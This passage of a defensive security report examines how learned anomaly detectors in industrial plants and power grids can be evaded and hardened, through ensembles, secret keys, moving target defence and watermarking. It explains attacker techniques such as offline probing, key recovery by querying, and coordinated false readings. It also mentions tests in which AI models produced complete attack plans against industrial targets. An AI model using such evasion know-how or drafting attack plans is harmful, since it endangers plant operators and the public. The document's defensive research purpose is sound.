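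Poisoning and backdoors require access to the training process or its data, and they change the model. The defender can keep old versions and compare them, restrict who can add training data, or go back to a model trained on trusted recordings. An existing blind spot is already part of the model as its designers built it, so comparing versions would not reveal it and restoring the original would not remove it.

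### One blind spot at many sites

A blind spot can be useful wherever the same detector is installed, while a false reading made for one plant at one moment is of little use elsewhere. Suppose a company has 40 pumping stations, and each station's detector misses 5% of harmful changes. If the misses are unrelated, a given change will go undetected at about two stations. If the stations behave alike and their detectors and settings are identical, a change that gets past one detector will get past all 40.

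Security researchers call this uniformity a monoculture. It makes offline probing more worthwhile, because a blind spot found once may work at every site. It also makes the search harder to notice. An attacker who took recordings from one station might leave traces there, but the logs at the other 39 would contain no record of the theft or of any failed attempts.

Barman, Chandrashekar and colleagues studied the problem on office computers in *Impact of IT Monoculture on Behavioral End Host Intrusion Detection* (2009). Many companies set the same threshold for the intrusion detector on every employee's computer. Administrators told the researchers that this made it easier to check compliance and interpret alarms. Some experts also defended monocultures, arguing that a common configuration can be a good defence if it is well tested and well understood.

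Barman and colleagues recorded network traffic from 350 computers over five weeks and calculated the threshold each computer would need for a false-alarm rate of 1%. For five of the six kinds of traffic they measured, these thresholds varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 across users. For one common type of network connection, the thresholds ranged from about 50 to 7,000. A shared threshold would therefore cause far too many false alarms for some users and give others almost no protection.

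Setting thresholds locally gave most users better results and limited how much malicious traffic an attacker could hide. In preliminary tests, sorting users into a few groups with different thresholds achieved most of the benefit. The benefit depended on how much a company cared about missed attacks, and was small if the company only wanted to avoid false alarms.

Office computers are only an analogy for industrial plants. Plants often differ in design and operation, so those that buy the same product may still have differently fitted detectors. Varying the settings helps against attacks that depend on the exact threshold, but it does little about blind spots that come from the scoring rule. For example, if 40 stations use change-point detection with 40 different thresholds, all 40 detectors will still ignore a constant offset.

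A monoculture also helps defenders. If the company finds a blind spot at one station, it knows to look for it at the other 39, and one correction may fix them all. Much the same applies to the vendor and its customers.

### What offline knowledge gets wrong

An offline search finds blind spots in the copy, which can quickly go out of date as the plant changes. The SWaT recordings cover only 11 days, yet Kravchik and Shabtai had to leave out five sensor-spoofing attacks because the sensors' statistics differed between the training and test recordings and the detector modeled them very poorly. An attacker's copy built from last year's data could match the plant even less well.

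A plant may also have several normal states. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that flow rates, pressures and temperatures in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant differ statistically across the three production modes studied. A copy trained on one mode could wrongly predict how a detector trained on several modes will respond, or how the plant will behave after it switches products.

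Local tuning is another source of error, because engineers may raise a threshold after too many false alarms or average the score over a longer period. The four-minute pH attack and the 40-minute tank attacks in Urbina and colleagues' study depended on knowing such settings. An attacker who isn't sure of the threshold has to stay well below it, which reduces the harm.

The plant may also have sensors that the copy lacks, and one of these could expose a harmful change that looked invisible offline, but only if it measured something the change affects. Even then, a third thermometer on the same pipe would not help the detector notice warmer water if the detector checked only whether all three agreed.

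Simulators add further uncertainty, since Blakely's detectors often did worse on the sodium loop than on the simulated chemical plant. It is also hard to build a simulator that accurately predicts how a particular plant will behave, which Walita and colleagues describe as an open research problem.

These errors make it risky to rely on offline results. Drift and retuning can easily undo a plan that depends on staying just below a threshold, but they are much less likely to affect a change that the detector's formula ignores altogether. The defender can't count on drift and retuning for protection either, because drift can also open new gaps.

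### From Stuxnet to the 2026 advisory

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, changed the rotation speed of centrifuges used to enrich uranium while falsified sensor readings concealed the change. This was a live attack on both the process and its monitoring, but it is not evidence that anyone exploited a blind spot in a learned detector.

The most recent official warning is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. It describes attackers who use AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against industrial controllers in the United States. The agencies published it on August 19, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), which also mentions reports from earlier that month of suspected Iranian state-backed attacks on water systems in several states.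 *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) notes that the advisory does not identify the attackers.

Parts of this activity resemble offline preparation. The agencies say the attackers are refining their techniques against specific controller models and reading data from controllers to understand the plants they belong to. They judge that the attackers are probably preparing for later disruption. They also say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. But the advisory is about access to controllers and doesn't mention learned detectors. Its main recommendations are to take controllers off the internet, install security updates, strengthen access controls and watch for unauthorised activity.

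AI models can also help with planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them for complete attack plans. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered at the frontier, succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Frenos did not name the models, so the difference is hard to explain. The tests measured only planning, not how well any model could carry out a plan or find a detector's blind spots.

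Neither the advisory nor any of the studies above describes an attacker exploiting a learned detector's blind spot in a working plant. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the detector would have raised no alarm and investigators could mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. Attackers may also have had little reason to try. The advisory describes controllers that are reachable from the internet and still have their default login settings, and an attacker can get into one of those without knowing anything about the detector.

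## Combining detectors that measure different things

An operator who can't remove a detector's blind spot can add other detectors that might catch the changes it misses. An ensemble is a group of detectors with a rule that combines their outputs into one result. How much an ensemble helps depends on the rule and on whether its detectors miss the same changes.

### Three combination rules

The ensemble can raise an alarm when any of its detectors does, when a majority do, or only when all do. Engineers call these r-out-of-n rules. With two detectors, the "any" rule is one-out-of-two and the "all" rule is two-out-of-two.

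Suppose three detectors watch a pump. Each misses 10% of faults and flags 0.1% of normal readings, and their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. Under the "any" rule, a fault goes unnoticed only if all three detectors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But a false alarm from any detector also counts, so the false-alarm rate rises to almost 0.3%. The table assumes one decision every 30 seconds.

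| Rule | Faults missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One detector alone | 10% | About 3 a day |
| Any of three | 0.1% | About 9 a day |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | About 3 a year |
| All three | 27.1% | About 1 in 950 years |

The last figure is not credible because it assumes that the three detectors' false alarms are independent, and a scheduled shutdown could easily set off all three at once.

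The "any" rule also looks better here than it would under a fixed limit on the ensemble's false-alarm rate. To keep the whole ensemble within 0.1%, each of the three members has to stay within about 0.033%, which requires a higher threshold. For the two thermometers, the threshold would rise from 0.66°C to about 0.72°C, and the detector would flag about 27% of readings with a 0.6°C fault instead of 38%. Three independent pairs of thermometers at the higher threshold would together flag about 60%, so combining them still helps, but much less than it would if each pair kept the lower threshold.

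Detectors that produce scores less often use less of the false-alarm budget. In Blakely's tests, the forecasting network produced about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each reading. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the network would add about one false alarm a week.

### Misses that coincide

Suppose each of the three pump detectors still misses 10% of faults, but they share a blind spot that covers 4% of faults, and their other misses are independent. The "any" rule then misses slightly more than 4% of faults, about 40 times the figure in the table. Adding more detectors with the same blind spot would not bring the miss rate below 4%.

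Safety engineers encountered the problem of correlated failures in software long before anyone considered it for learned detectors. If two versions of a program each fail once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in a million. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) reports that failures were strongly correlated in experiments with real software, so combined systems were much less reliable than they would have been if failures were independent. They were still much more reliable, on average, than single versions.

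Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to intrusion detectors. Some attacks are harder to detect than others, so they give each attack x a probability θ_A(x) that detector A misses it and a probability θ_B(x) that detector B does. Averaged over all attacks, these are the overall miss rates Q_A and Q_B. If the two detectors err independently on any particular attack, the chance that both miss the next one is

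P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the detectors tend to miss the same kinds of attack, and negative when each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose half of a pump's faults are slow leaks and half are sudden failures. If each detector misses 20% of the leaks and none of the sudden failures, each misses 10% of faults overall, and both miss 4% of the leaks, or 2% of all faults. That is twice the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all faults. If instead one misses only 20% of the leaks and the other only 20% of the sudden failures, each still misses 10% overall, but they never both miss the same fault.

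The two detectors that perform best individually are not necessarily the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack, because the pair can't miss more of any type than its better member does. For equipment faults, if detector A misses 20% of leaks and 2% of sudden failures, while B misses 3% and 18%, the pair misses at most 3% of leaks and 2% of sudden failures, however strongly their errors correlate. If the two types are equally common, that is at most 2.5% of all faults.

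*Detecting Malicious Web Scraping Activity* (Marques, Dabbabi and colleagues, 2018) measured the overlap between two real detectors, a commercial product and a travel company's own tool. Both looked for automated programs copying data from the company's website. The company had labelled about five million requests from five days of traffic, 96% of them as malicious.

| Detector or rule | Malicious requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged |
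| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's own tool | 58.0% | 21.5% |
| Commercial product | 31.4% | 0.3% |
| One-out-of-two | 61.1% | 21.6% |
| Two-out-of-two | 28.4% | 0.2% |

Of the malicious requests, 38.9% got past both tools, compared with the 28.8% expected if their misses had been independent. Together, the tools detected only three percentage points more of the malicious requests than the company's tool alone, with almost no additional false alarms. Compared with the commercial product alone, the combination nearly doubled detection but produced about 70 times as many false alarms.

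The two tools overlap partly because both count how many pages a visitor opens in a session. The commercial product correctly flagged 36,531 requests on that basis, and the company's tool missed only 52 of them. The commercial product also ran tests inside the visitor's browser, which the company's tool did not. Yet the company's tool caught about 93.5% of the connections that failed those tests, because they came from computers on its blacklist. Two detectors can therefore measure different things and still catch much of the same traffic. Web traffic is very different from plant readings, so these rates are weak evidence about industrial detectors, but the same calculation would work for any pair of detectors with labelled results.

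### What has to differ between members

The usual argument for combining detectors assumes that they catch different kinds of anomalies. In *The Effects of Algorithmic Diversity on Anomaly Detector Performance*, Tan and Maxion (2005) pointed out that no earlier study had measured the effects of diversity among anomaly detectors, and set out to explore them by experiment. Their 2002 tests give a reason for caution, because the probability-based detector caught every inserted sequence by itself. Adding stide would have gained nothing in those tests, even though it uses a different algorithm.

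Blakely's results suggest that the quantity a detector measures is a better guide than the name of its algorithm. One detector often missed an anomaly that another detected perfectly, as with the frozen sensors. Blakely concludes that a few classical detectors may be enough, but only if they don't all measure the same kind of quantity.

Detectors with different architectures can still measure the same thing. Erba and colleagues tested three neural networks that shared a scoring rule, and the same altered readings got past all three. Principal component analysis and change-point detection are much simpler than those networks, but they make a more useful pair because the first scores levels and the second scores changes.

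Suppose the water in the thermometer example is normally at 60°C, and three detectors monitor it. One compares thermometer A with thermometer B, one scores how fast the readings change, and one is a limit alarm set at 75°C.

| What happens | A compared with B | Rate of change | Limit alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone drifts up by 1°C over a day | Alarm | – | – |
| Both jump to 70°C | – | Alarm | – |
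| Both creep up to 80°C | – | – | Alarm |
| The water overheats while both show yesterday's readings | – | – | – |

The "any" rule catches the first three events, but a majority vote catches none, because only one detector responds to each. Voting works best when several detectors can detect the same fault, and it loses much of the benefit of combining detectors that measure different things. With Blakely's frozen sensors on the real plant, for example, the best detectors from the four families flagged 100%, 10%, 2% and 0% of readings, so a rule that required alarms from any two of them would have flagged at most 12%.

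Some detectors in a combination may be unable to respond to an anomaly at all, such as those of Blakely's that received only some of the plant's channels. A majority vote would still count their lack of response as a vote against the alarm.

An ensemble can avoid this if its response depends on which members raised the alarm, as well as how many. Magalhães Marques (2022), in *Using design diversity and optimal adjudication for detecting malicious web scraping*, studied optimal adjudication, which sets a separate response for each pattern of alarms based on the harm a miss or a false alarm would do. Three detectors can produce eight such patterns. The ensemble could act on a lone alarm from a reliable rate-of-change detector, for instance, but ignore one from a noisier detector. To use this method, a plant has to estimate how often each pattern accompanies a real fault, and few plants have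 enough labelled faults to do that.

### Large pools of detectors

Another way to combine detectors is to average their scores and set one threshold on the average, which needs no labelled faults. Parrino and colleagues averaged all 29 of their methods on EDF's cooling-water data, and the result ranked among the top six. When they used labels to select the best few detectors before averaging, the ensembles ranked in the top two, and one beat the best single detector. An operator without labels couldn't select detectors this way, and Parrino and colleagues describe doing so without labels as the main remaining challenge.

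Averaging is a poor way to catch a fault that only one or two detectors pick up, though it is attractive because nobody can know beforehand which of the 29 methods will do best on a new plant. If one detector gives a reading a score of 10 and the other 28 give it a score of 1, the average is only about 1.3. On EDF's data, averaging would tend to strengthen the evidence for the obvious clusters of clogging events, which most detectors found, and weaken the evidence for isolated events.

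The "any" rule would keep the alarms from the minority of detectors, but in a pool this large it would also raise many false ones. If 29 detectors each had an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1% on hourly readings, they would together raise about 250 false alarms a year, while the plant had fewer than one clogging shutdown a year.

The detectors also agreed on some false alarms. Besides the two scheduled shutdowns, many flagged 20 March 2007, when high river flow preceded a peak spring tide. These conditions favour clogging, and Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have prevented a shutdown by acting early. Agreement between detectors is therefore good evidence that something unusual happened, but someone who knows the plant still has to find out whether it was harmful.

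Adding more detectors to an ensemble doesn't necessarily improve it. *Less Is More* (2026) tested all 2,036 combinations of two or more detectors from a set of 11, on 22 public datasets. Performance levelled off after three detectors. An ensemble of an isolation forest and three detectors that rely on distances or histograms scored 0.450 for the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1. All 11 together scored 0.434 and took about seven times as long to train.

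The difference between 0.450 and 0.434 is not statistically significant. The search could also choose from 330 groups of four but only one group of 11, which favors the smaller size. It is therefore safer to conclude that the extra seven detectors added nothing measurable. An isolation forest alone scored 0.439. The ensembles beat several weaker single detectors but did not significantly outperform the strongest ones, so their main benefit was protection against choosing a bad detector.

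The study also tried giving less weight to members whose scores were correlated. F1 varied by only 0.004 across four weighting schemes, so the choice of members mattered more than how the ensemble weighted them. The datasets were tables of separate observations, not streams of sensor readings, and nobody had designed the anomalies to evade detection. However, *Less Is More* cites an industrial ensemble of six detectors in which an automatic scheduler gave most of the influence to three or four at a time.

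### An attacker who knows every member

All these figures are averages over faults or attacks that nobody tailored to the ensemble, but an attacker can choose the change that the ensemble is least likely to catch. In the pump example with a shared blind spot, the "any" rule catches almost 96% of random faults but none of those in the blind spot.

The rule for combining detectors determines which blind spots an attacker can use. If any one detector can trigger an alarm, the attacker has to keep a change below every detector's threshold. If an alarm requires a majority of three detectors, the attacker has to evade only two. If it requires all of them, evading one is enough, so adding a detector can only give the attacker more options.

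The combination rule also determines how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm. Suppose three detectors tolerate a particular kind of temperature error up to 2°C, 5°C and 9°C. The "any" rule limits the attacker to 2°C, the majority rule to 5°C and the "all" rule to 9°C. Raising the detectors' thresholds to stay within a shared false-alarm budget would increase all three limits.

Software security has a more ambitious version of the "any" rule. *N-Variant Systems* describes running several automatically varied versions of a program on the same input and checking for differences in behavior. An attacker has to compromise every version with that one input. If the designers ensure that no input of a given class can do this, attacks of that class are impossible, even for someone who knows exactly how the versions work. For an ensemble of detectors to give the same guarantee, no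 harmful change could fall in the blind spots of all its members. Blakely's 11 detectors do not meet this condition, because every family missed replay.

For simple detectors, you can calculate whether adding another detector closes an exact blind spot. The detector that compares the thermometers has a sensitivity of +1 to A and −1 to B, so equal shifts cancel. If a second detector predicts A from the heater's power draw, a shift in A changes its residual, so no false shift in A and B can cancel in both detectors. If the second detector instead compares B with A, its sensitivities are −1 to A and +1 to B, so equal shifts still cancel, even if it uses a much larger network.

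An attacker who can also falsify the heater's power reading can restore the blind spot by raising both temperatures and the reported power together. A linear ensemble always has an exact blind spot if the attacker controls more readings than the ensemble has independent residuals. Liu, Ning and Reiter used the same counting argument for power grids. A useful new detector therefore forces the attacker to control another sensor, which may be in another building or on another network.

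Combining detectors adds much less to the work of searching for a blind spot. Littlewood and Strigini compare two attackers facing N servers. One must guess a separate password for each server, and so needs about N times the effort. The other discovers a flaw common to all the servers and needs almost no extra effort. Offline probing is closer to the second case when detectors share a blind spot. Even when they don't, someone with copies of all the detectors can test each candidate change against the whole set in one run. An operator can make those copies harder to obtain by keeping one detector secret, but this protects the system only while that detector stays secret.

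Detectors trained on the same data are especially likely to fail together. They may all learn to treat the same long-standing fault as normal, and if the plant later changes, their thresholds may all become outdated at once. In the test by Shi and colleagues, four of five detectors each flagged at least 78% of normal readings from a later period. Even with the least possible overlap, three or more of those four would have flagged the same reading at least 56% of the time, so a majority vote of all five would have flagged more than half of the normal readings.

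A shared data feed can also make combined detectors fail together. Blakely gave all 11 detectors the same pre-processed readings, which made the comparison fair. In a working plant, however, an attacker who altered the readings before pre-processing would alter them for every detector.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to reduce shared failures. Separation removes shared causes, for example by giving each detector its own data feed and training recordings. Forced diversity requires the designs to differ, in the hope that their weaknesses will differ too. Tailored diversity goes further by choosing each new detector for its strength against what the existing ones are most likely to miss.

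Detectors that score levels and detectors that score changes both tend to miss a sensor frozen at its usual average. Adding a check for abnormally small variation, similar to the one that Liu, Wu and Liu tested on power-grid data, would cover this gap. Replayed readings are harder to catch with an added detector, because even their noise is genuine. In a steady plant, that detector would probably need a measurement that the attacker can't replay.

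## Keeping detectors secret or changing them

An offline search is only as good as the searcher's copy of the detector. Operators can keep part of the detector secret, so that outsiders can't make a good copy. They can also change the detector or the plant from time to time, so that any copy goes out of date.

### What an operator can hide

A hidden detector is one whose existence, settings or random choices the operator keeps secret from possible attackers. Each secret protects in a different way. A plant with two thermometers on a heated pipe could, for example, add a second detector that checks the temperature against the power the heater draws.

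If outsiders don't know that the second detector exists, an attacker who raises both temperature readings has no reason to falsify the heater's power as well, and sets off an alarm. Secrecy may work only once, because a quick response from the staff would suggest to the attacker that something had detected the attack.

An attacker who knows about the second detector but not which sensors it reads has to guess, or falsify every reading that might reveal the change. This is much harder in a plant with hundreds of instruments than in a stage with five, where the secrecy adds little protection.

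Hiding the trained parameters helped somewhat in the WADI tests by Erba and colleagues, but someone with the training data and settings can sometimes reproduce the parameters exactly.

The last secret is a random key, a number that each site generates for itself to alter how its detector works. For example, the key might determine which sensors the detector compares. Detectors of the same product at two sites can then respond differently to the same readings.

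| Secret | Who probably knows it anyway | What it takes to recover from a leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence of the detector | Installers, and whoever answers its alarms | Nothing restores the surprise |
| Sensors it reads | Engineers with access to drawings and configuration files | A redesigned detector, perhaps with new instruments |
| Trained parameters | The vendor, and anyone with access to the detector's computer | Retraining, which may produce much the same model |
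| Random key | Ideally, only the detector's computer | A new key at one site |

### Why keys are better secrets than designs

Kerckhoffs' principle, named after a 19th-century Dutch cryptographer, holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* included the same idea among its principles for computer security, under the name "open design".

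The argument for relying on a secret key rather than a secret design is mostly practical. A detector's design is hard to keep secret because programmers, installers and maintenance staff all need to know parts of it, and replacing it is expensive. A key is short, few people need access to it, and an operator can replace it without redesigning anything. If a company with 40 pumping stations relies on a secret design, one leak exposes all 40, whereas a leaked key exposes only one station if each has its own.

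Experience with commercial security products supports the principle. In *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues analysed how network intrusion detectors match traffic against undisclosed rules. They concluded that keeping the rules secret doesn't necessarily make a detector harder to evade.

Kerckhoffs' principle applies less well to anomaly detectors than to ciphers, though. An almost correct key is useless against a good cipher, but two detectors with different keys may behave almost identically, because both have to accept the same normal readings. Suppose a key selects 20 of a plant's 40 sensors, and the detector checks whether those 20 agree. About 138 billion selections are possible, far too many to try. But a change that keeps all 40 sensors in agreement gets past every possible detector of this kind, so an attacker who knows of such a change doesn't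 need the key.

### Detectors with keys

The best-known keyed detectors inspect network traffic. Anagram, from 2006, learns which short sequences of bytes occur in normal traffic and scores each packet by the share of its sequences that are unfamiliar. A packet with 20 unfamiliar sequences out of 200, for instance, scores 10%. An attacker can lower this score by padding a malicious packet with normal content.

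Anagram's randomised testing makes padding less effective. It splits each packet into parts according to a secret pattern, scores the parts separately and uses the highest score. If a packet's 20 unfamiliar sequences all fall in one half, that half scores 20%, compared with 10% for the whole packet. An attacker who doesn't know the pattern can't tell where the padding has to go.

With the secret pattern, the false-alarm rate in the designers' tests was about the same on average as without randomisation, but it varied more, and very uneven splits performed badly. Some keys are therefore worse than others, and an operator would need to test a key before relying on it.

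Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) proposed another detector for network packets, *KIDS* (Keyed Intrusion Detection System). Both the model it learns and the score it calculates depend on a secret key. An attacker who knows the algorithm and has recordings of normal traffic, but not the key, should therefore be unable to build an accurate copy.

Keyed learning, a scheme from 2019, extends the idea to any learning method. The key can determine which recordings the detector trains on, which features it uses, and which algorithm and settings it applies. The key can also vary when the detector checks for anomalies or retrains, much as a guard might vary the times of a patrol.

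A key adds little protection when data are plentiful and the pattern is easy to learn, because the defender and the attacker then arrive at nearly the same model even if they train on different recordings. A detector trained on the two thermometers will learn that A equals B whichever recordings the key selects. In the experiments by Erba and colleagues, limiting the attacker to 5% of the normal recordings gave the detector little protection, so a key that only selected training data would probably not have helped much either.

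Keys that select sensors or features can change a detector's behaviour much more, but they can also make it worse at catching ordinary faults, because a random key could easily leave out the one reading that would reveal a fault. The operator can test keys and discard those that perform poorly, but the tests require examples of faults, which most plants lack.

### What attackers learn by querying

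Researchers recovered the secrets of both Anagram and KIDS. Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015), in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, found that recovering the key is "extremely simple" for an attacker who can interact with the detector and get feedback on each attempt. They needed only a small number of queries in each of two settings, and concluded that KIDS doesn't provide the security its designers claimed.

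Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, similarly concluded that an attacker could discover Anagram's secret information by querying the detector, then use that information to evade detection.

Despite these results, a key hinders offline probing. Both attackers needed outputs from a detector that held the right key, and someone working offline with a copy of the software and some recordings can't get them. The key's strength therefore depends on whether the operator can deny attackers those outputs or notice when they try to get them.

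Keeping a detector secret may be easier in a plant than on a network. A network detector receives traffic from many outsiders, and an attacker can often tell whether a message got through. To test a plant's detector, an attacker has to interfere with the plant's readings or equipment, and each failed attempt may set off an alarm. The attacker also needs a way to see the result, such as access to the alarm log or a remote monitoring screen. Restricting access to alarm records therefore also helps keep the detector secret.

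Each copy of the detector needs its own key, because a second copy with the same key can undo this protection. If a company uses the plant's key on a training simulator or demonstration system, someone with access to that system can probe the detector offline, making as many queries as they like without disturbing the plant.

Changing the key regularly also helps if recovering it takes longer than the time between changes. Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can get ten a day without anyone noticing. The attack takes 20 days, so if the operator replaces the key every week, it expires first. If 20 answers are enough, the attack takes only two days, and weekly replacement gives little protection. The KIDS result suggests that designers should measure how many answers an attacker needs instead of assuming that the number is large.

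Using a different key at each site also makes it less likely that one blind spot will work at every site. Suppose a change prepared offline has a 40% chance of getting past a detector with a random key. If a company's 40 pumping stations all share one key, the change has a 40% chance of going undetected at all of them. If the keys differ and the chances are independent, it goes undetected at about 16 stations and sets off alarms at about 24. The average number of misses is the same, but the company is almost certain to get a warning. Separate keys don't help against changes that get past the detector whatever the key.

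### Changing the physical system

Operators can also change the plant itself so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. In a moving target defence, the operator adjusts physical settings from time to time, so false readings prepared for the old settings are no longer consistent with each other.

For example, a pipe might carry 100 litres of water per second, which a valve splits equally between two branches. A detector checks that the two branches' flow meters agree. An attacker plans to add 10 to both readings, which would then show 60 and 60 and raise no alarm. Before the attack, the operator turns the valve so that the branches carry 60 and 40, and the detector now checks that the first reading is 1.5 times the second. The attacker's additions produce readings of 70 and 50, but 1.5 × 50 is 75, so the residual is 5 instead of zero.

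The change has moved the blind spot, not closed it. An attacker who learns the new split can make the false readings fit again.

Some power grids have an equivalent of the valve, devices called D-FACTS that adjust the reactance of individual lines. Reactance measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current, and it helps determine how power divides between routes. Operators can use D-FACTS to steer power, and could also use them to disrupt the false readings that Liu, Ning and Reiter showed would otherwise pass the residual check.

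*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing the new settings on a simulated 118-bus grid, where about a fifth of the lines had adjustable devices. The simulated attacker knew the grid as it was before the change but not the change itself. The table shows how often the usual residual check caught the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate.

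| How the method chooses settings | Detection rate | Added generation cost per hour | Plans with a workable power flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimisation that weighs cost against detection | 95.7% | $5,300 | 97.7% |
| Optimisation for robustness to the worst attacks | 93.8% | $8,900 | 95.0% |
| Faster optimisation with simplified measures | 93.2% | $15,700 | 90.7% |
| Optimisation with a neural network estimating cost | 94.4% | $12,900 | 77.3% |
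| Reinforcement learning | 88.3% | $7,600 | 78.7% |
| A simpler generative network | 78.1% | $10,200 | 89.7% |
| Xiao and Weng's generative networks | 98.5% | $1,700 | 94.3% |

Changing the grid's settings adds cost because the grid normally runs at the settings that make generation cheapest. At $1,700 an hour, the cheapest method would cost about $15 million over a year of continuous use, and the most expensive about $138 million. In this comparison, spending more didn't improve detection, because the methods differed in how well they searched for good settings.

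The detection rates would probably be lower in a real control room. A false-alarm rate of 5% is fifty times the rate Blakely allowed, and a stricter threshold would catch fewer attacks. The simulated attacks were also large and covered the whole grid. A false change confined to an area where no line's reactance had changed would fit the new settings as well as it fitted the old ones. Protecting that area would require adjustable devices on its lines.

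Xiao and Weng designed their method mainly to make changes less predictable. Existing methods usually choose one plan for each operating condition, so similar conditions on different days can lead to the same settings, which an attacker who has seen them before may recognise. Their networks generate several good plans, five in the main tests, and the operator can choose among them at random. The alternatives also help when some devices are busy with ordinary work. With about 20% of the devices unavailable, the method still had a usable plan for about 80% of operating conditions, compared with roughly 25% for the optimisation that produced a single plan.

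In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) change both the grid and the detector to defend against attacks designed to get past the residual check and a neural network at the same time. The network had learned from labelled examples of simulated attacks, so it was not an anomaly detector. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of the original network.

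The defence replaces the network with a pool of varied versions. The operator makes random changes to the original's parameters, retrains each version on different data, and trains some of them on examples of evasive attacks. The operator then combines the versions' outputs by vote and replaces the whole pool at intervals. In simulations, the pool alone detected these attacks with an accuracy of up to 94.2%. Combining the pool with moderate changes to the grid's reactance raised accuracy above 99% and required fewer versions. Changing the reactance alone could also expose the attacks, but the changes had to be larger and more expensive.

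Combining retraining with changes to the grid makes sense because retraining mainly affects blind spots that depend on chance, while changing the grid alters the relations between sensors that cause other blind spots. Neither helps if the scoring rule ignores the harmful change.

Changing the plant also means updating every learned detector connected to it. A detector trained before the operator turned the valve in the pipe example would flag the new split as a fault, even though it is normal. Chen and colleagues prepare the next pool while the current settings are still in use, with a training method that adapts to new settings from few examples. They cite earlier estimates that changing the settings every few hours is enough, because an attacker needs time to learn the new ones. An attacker who can read the settings directly from the control system would not need that time.

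### A secret signal in the commands

Physical watermarking, also called dynamic watermarking, is a different defence that addresses replay, which no detector family in Blakely's study caught. It adds a small random signal, known to the controller but not to the attacker, to the commands that the controller sends to the plant. This exposes replayed readings, because they contain the response to an old signal instead of the current one. Research on watermarking dates to at least 2009, and *DynaMark* (2025) applies it to the controllers of industrial machine tools.

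In the thermometer example, suppose the controller nudges the heater up or down at random before each reading, and each nudge briefly warms or cools the water by 0.1°C. The detector includes the effect of each nudge in its prediction. If the readings are genuine, the residual is noise unrelated to the nudges. If the readings are a replay, they don't contain the predicted response, so the residual tends to be 0.1°C too low after an upward nudge and 0.1°C too high after a downward one. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes this correlation between the residual and the nudges as the sign of a replay attack.

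A single reading can't reveal such a small error, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2°C. The detector has to average the error over many readings, reversing its sign after each downward nudge. After 100 readings, which take 50 minutes at one every 30 seconds, the average would be close to zero for genuine data and about −0.1°C for a replay. The random error in the average would be about 0.02°C, or about a fifth of that gap.

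Doubling the nudges to 0.2°C would give the same gap after about 25 readings, or 12 and a half minutes, but the water temperature would swing twice as far. The main drawback of watermarking is that a stronger signal makes detection easier but control worse. Designers can decide how much control performance they are willing to lose and choose the signal that gives the best detection within that limit. More frequent movement may also wear out valves and other actuators sooner.

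The signal is fairly easy to add to an existing plant. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) adds it to the controller's output without redesigning the controller or the detector. Designers can precisely calculate the improvement in detection and the loss of performance for linear systems, in which effects grow in proportion to their causes. The paper proposes a way to evaluate both for nonlinear systems, where the calculation is harder.

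*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the method to controllers that rely on cameras. A learned model predicts how the camera's view should respond to each command, so the detector can check the images for the secret signal. The design also accounts for safety when choosing the signal. If the detector's confidence that an attack is under way gets high enough, the system switches to a backup controller that doesn't use the camera. False images can't affect this controller, but it also lacks the information that real images would provide.

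Watermarking tests only whether the readings respond to the current commands, so it can miss inaccurate readings. If an attacker adds 20°C to both live temperature readings, they still contain the small responses to the nudges, and the watermark check passes. The check also depends on keeping the signal secret, and an attacker who can read the controller's commands as well as replace the sensor readings can see it.

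### Hidden monitoring for reactors

Secrecy is hard to rely on for nuclear reactors because so much about their design is public. In *Development of Defenses against False Data Injection Attacks for Nuclear Power Plants*, a Purdue University study for Sandia National Laboratories, Li, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues (2018) assume that a state-sponsored attacker has already got past the network defences and has the raw process data. They then examine whether monitoring based on the reactor's physics could still expose false readings.

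The researchers first used simulations to examine how much an attacker could learn. They concluded that someone with public technical knowledge and access to a reactor's measurements could approximate its behaviour well enough to falsify data without triggering the plant's existing consistency checks. They also found that neural networks alone would not predict the reactor reliably across a wide range of conditions, so the attacker would also need a physical model.

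A passive defence calculates a signature of genuine behaviour from the sensor readings and compares new data with it. Li and colleagues expect this to fail if the attacker knows how to calculate the signature, because the attacker has the same data and similar models. It could work if the operator kept the mathematical definition secret.

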